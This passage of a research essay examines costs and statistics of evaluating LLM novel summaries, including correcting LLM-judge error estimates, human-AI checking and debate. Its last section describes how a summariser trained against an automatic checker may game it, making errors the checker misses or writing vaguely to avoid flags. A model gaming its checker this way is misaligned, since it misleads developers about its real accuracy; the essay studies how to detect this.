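The labels stay valid. If a summary from 2024 gave the wrong motive for a murder, it is still wrong. But a newer model asked to summarise or check the same novel may have been trained on text that reveals the plot. Its training data may also include the summaries and labels, because Kim and colleagues put them online.

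No one seems to have measured how quickly a new book loses its value as a test. Researchers could do so by asking each new model the same questions about a novel, without giving it the text, and recording when the answers start to improve.

### Fewer errors for the money

FABLES readers cost $40 per summary, regardless of how many errors they found. Dividing the cost by the number of unfaithful claims gives the cost of finding each error. The table leaves out Claude 3 Opus's two failed summaries.

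| Summariser | Unfaithful claims found | Reader cost per unfaithful claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 82 | $13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68 | $15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 43 | $24 |
| GPT-4 | 31 | $34 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12 | $80 |

If a newer model made one unfaithful claim in every ten summaries, finding each one would cost $400.

The expense matters less to someone who only wants an error rate, because twelve errors in 571 claims are enough to show that Opus's rate was probably between 1% and 4%. It is a bigger problem for anyone who needs the errors themselves, to study them or to test a checker. The seven-book test of automatic checkers used 69 unfaithful claims. Collecting that many from a summariser as good as Opus would take about 138 summaries and $5,500, which is more than all the readers for FABLES were paid.

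### Correcting a checker's count

The same number of readers might help evaluate more summaries if researchers used their judgments to measure an automated checker's error rates. The checker could then judge new summaries alone, and the researchers could use those rates to correct its total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

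A checker's flags are a mixture of real errors it caught and false alarms:

flag rate = recall × true error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true error rate)

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of faithful claims that the checker wrongly flags. Solving for the true error rate gives:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the seven-book test, Opus caught 41 of 69 unfaithful claims (59.4%) and wrongly flagged 31 of 654 faithful ones (4.7%). It flagged 72 of the 723 claims, or 10.0%:

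(0.0996 − 0.0474) / (0.5942 − 0.0474) ≈ 0.095

That has to match the 9.5% that readers found, because all the numbers come from the same claims. The formula becomes useful when Opus checks new summaries that no reader has seen.

Suppose Opus checked a huge new batch of claims and again flagged 10%. The estimated error rate would again be about 9.5%, but it depends on Opus's recall, which was measured on only 69 claims and is 59%, give or take 12 percentage points. If the true recall were 48%, the error rate would be about 12%, and if it were 71%, about 8%. The false-alarm rate was measured on 654 claims, but it adds even more uncertainty because it applies to the great majority of claims, so a small change in it has a large effect. Together, these uncertainties make the estimate 9.5%, give or take 3.4 points, however many new claims Opus checks.

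If readers had instead labelled 723 of the new claims directly, the margin would have been about 2.1 points. Around 290 direct labels would be as precise as the corrected estimate, so using 723 labels to calibrate Opus would save labels only if researchers reused the calibration for at least three summarisers.

Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. They tested seven models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. A current model might be accurate enough on novels, but someone would have to measure its recall on them first.

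### When the correction makes things worse

Reusing a calibration assumes that the checker is equally good at judging every summariser. The formula still works if a new summariser makes more or fewer errors, but not if its errors are harder to catch.

In the seven-book test, Opus caught nine of GPT-4's 11 unfaithful claims (82%) and nine of GPT-4 Turbo's 17 (53%). With counts this small, the difference may be due to chance. Opus's average recall also varied by book, from 42% for *Viciously Yours* to 100% for *Sorrow and Bliss*. If recall really depends on the book, the 12-point margin of error is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 69 claims were independent.

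Applying the pooled correction to individual summarisers can make error estimates less accurate. It works well for Opus's own summaries, turning a flag rate of 5.0% into an error rate of 0.4%, close to the readers' 0.7%. But it raises GPT-4's rate from 11.7% to 12.6%, although readers found 6.7%, and lowers Mixtral's from 8.0% to 6.0%, although readers found 11.1%. Opus's raw flags had already wrongly placed GPT-4's error rate 3.6 points above Mixtral's, and the correction widens that gap to 6.6 points.

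*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes this failure. The correction divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a mismatch between two models grows as the checker gets weaker. Opus has a divisor of 0.55, which nearly doubles the mismatch. In Fiedler's test on biology questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, two language models judged the answers of two others and were much better at recognising one model's mistakes than the other's. With a shared calibration, the corrected comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

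Fiedler recommends measuring the checker's accuracy separately for each model before sharing a calibration between models. This requires human labels for every model, which reduces the savings.

Researchers don't always have labels for the cases that matter. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs after being calibrated on 164. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for human pairs, which they acknowledge they hadn't tested. Applying a recall measured on novels to summaries of contracts would require a much bigger assumption.

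### A few readers and many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing a calibration from another summariser. The checker judges all the new claims, and readers judge a random sample of the same claims:

estimate = checker's flag rate on the other claims + (readers' rejection rate − checker's flag rate) in the sample

For example, suppose a checker flags 10% of a new model's claims. In the sample, it flags 11% and readers reject 8%. The estimate is 10 + (8 − 11) = 7%. The sample shows how far off the checker is for this particular model, so the estimate is right on average even if the checker is biased. A refined version gives the checker less weight when it is unreliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered estimates vary less than those from the correction formula.

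When there are many more machine labels than human ones, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the readers'. On the FABLES counts, that correlation is 0.54 for Opus and 0.32 for GPT-4 Turbo, so Opus would have saved about 29% of the human labels and GPT-4 Turbo about 10%. Using Opus this way in 2024 would have lost money, because each of its many extra checks cost nearly as much as a reader's label.

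Better checkers will save more human labels, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of removing its bias can save more than half of them. The limit would apply to Opus's own summaries of the seven books, because readers accepted 99% of the claims in them, while Opus's verdicts on those claims were right only 94% of the time. So a checker has to improve faster than the summarisers to be more useful.

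Comparing two summarisers is a slightly different problem. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) adapted the method to compare two systems and tested it on six machine-translation datasets. It generally worked best when both systems had translated the same sentences, because the researchers could then compare scores sentence by sentence. Two summaries of a novel make different claims, so their scores would most naturally be compared book by book, and FABLES has only 26 books.

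Cutting the labels by 29% could shorten each reader's work, but researchers would still need someone who had read each book. The method in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) may be better suited to a shortage of readers. It uses machine labels to choose which items people check, and its estimates remain valid whenever the checking stops. Researchers could therefore recruit readers one book at a time and stop once the estimate was precise enough.

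### Judging a book in parts

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2021 that work too large for one person to judge should instead be split into parts small enough for someone to check. For a book summary made by hierarchical merging, one person can compare a chunk with its summary, and another can compare a merged summary with the ones it came from, without either of them having to know the whole book.

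Dividing a book's chunks among several people would let researchers judge texts that no one has read yet, and the judges could work at the same time. It wouldn't reduce the total amount of reading. The average FABLES novel fills about 60 chunks of 2,048 tokens, and reading them all would still take six hours.

Every judge can be right about a part while the finished summary is wrong. Suppose Anna tells a neighbour in chapter 3 that she is selling the printing press to pay her brother's debts, but admits in chapter 30 that he had none and that she wanted the money for her passage to Amsterdam. A summary of chapter 3 that gives the debts as her motive could pass, because nothing in that chapter contradicts her. If the summary of chapter 30 leaves out the admission, a judge who checks the combined summary against the chapter summaries won't see a conflict either.

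Omissions are even harder to judge, because someone checking one chunk of *Divine Rivals* can't know which detail in Carver's letter will later help identify him as Roman. If the summary leaves that detail out, the omission looks like sensible shortening.

FABLES gives only a rough idea of how many errors would be missed. Someone who saw the right chunk would probably catch most of the claims that readers could refute in one step, which make up just over a third of the total. Whether they would catch the half that needed indirect reasoning depends on how far apart the relevant facts were, which Kim and colleagues didn't record.

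OpenAI itself had people who had read the whole book judge the finished summaries. Researchers can now test judging by parts directly, because FABLES+ keeps every intermediate summary. They could have different people check each step, then ask people who had already read the book how many errors remained in the summaries that passed. They would learn little about models that process a novel whole, since those models produce no intermediate summaries to check.

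### Letting a model gather the evidence

A model could instead find the passages relevant to a claim and let a person judge it. This could help someone who hasn't read the book, but they might simply trust the model.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked crowd workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 single sentences from chatbot answers, using web searches. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several workers 80.6%, and an AI checker that also searched the web 87.7%.

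The checker was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers measured confidence by running it 50 times per sentence and taking the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority vote. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

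Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Workers relied too much on the checker when they saw its verdict, explanation or confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations made them more accurate where the checker was right and no less accurate where it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. As workers gained practice, though, this evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

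The evidence for longer texts is weaker. Highlighting relevant sentences didn't help Krishna and colleagues' annotators. GPT-4's suggestions may have helped the *STORYSUMM* freelancers find more errors, but their 15 false alarms look like the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found.

Jain and colleagues also review earlier experiments with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They conclude that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A judge who hasn't read the novel knows less about it than debaters who have, so debate may suit book summaries better than tasks where the judge can see everything.

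Novels pose two problems that web searches mostly don't. Short quotations often make little sense out of context, so the model would need to supply whole scenes. The model also can't show that something never happens by quoting a passage. If Anna's brother appears in 40 scenes and the model offers the three most relevant, a person who reads only those has to trust that she doesn't confess to him in the other 37. Hiding the model's verdict doesn't remove the need for this trust, because the model still chooses the evidence.

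Sending only the uncertain claims to readers could also be expensive. Checking one claim against a whole novel costs about $1, so running a checker 50 times to measure its confidence would cost around $50 per claim before any discount for repeated text, or 30 times the price of a reader. This approach would need a cheaper measure of confidence.

Researchers could test model assistance on novels by extending the search-box experiment proposed earlier, in which people who haven't read the books check 410 FABLES claims. One extra group could see scenes chosen by a model, and another could see the same scenes plus the model's verdict on each claim. Each group would cost about $1,230 at FABLES rates. Comparing these two groups on the claims the model got wrong would show how much its verdict misled people.

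### Training on faithfulness labels

Developers can also use faithfulness labels to train a summariser, by rewarding it for claims labelled faithful. Hiring readers to provide these labels is too expensive, since judging 10,000 summaries would cost $400,000. Kim and colleagues suggested that better automatic checkers could provide them instead.

A checker used this way can reward the errors it misses. Suppose training removed every kind of error that Opus caught in the seven-book test, replaced those claims with true ones and changed nothing else. Of the 69 unfaithful claims, 28 would remain, and three-quarters of those would need indirect reasoning to refute. The error rate would fall from 9.5% to 3.9%, but Opus would catch none of the remaining errors, so its recall would drop from 59% to zero. Anyone who applied the correction formula with the old recall would conclude that almost no errors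 were left.

Actual training could go worse, because a model may learn to make new errors that the checker accepts. It may also learn to write vaguely or leave out anything complicated, since a claim that Iris "faces personal challenges" is less likely to be flagged than one about who wrote the letters. Opus's false alarms would strengthen that incentive, because a good part of the penalty would fall on accurate statements.

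*Averaging Bias* includes a warning that models trained on people's labels for whole summaries may inherit their tolerance of single errors.

Later work has used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, to try to keep models faithful to a source. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) trains models on artificial tasks. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a model to update a summary as new text arrives, and includes a checker that labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither, much as the FABLES checkers did. *MaxIM*'s material is research papers and chatbot conversations, so it doesn't show whether training would remove the indirect errors found in summaries of novels.

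Developers who train a model against a checker could keep some new books and their readers out of training. Having those readers judge 26 summaries from before training and 26 from after would cost about $2,080. If the checker's flags fell much faster than the readers' rejections, the model would have learned to satisfy the checker more than to summarize books accurately.
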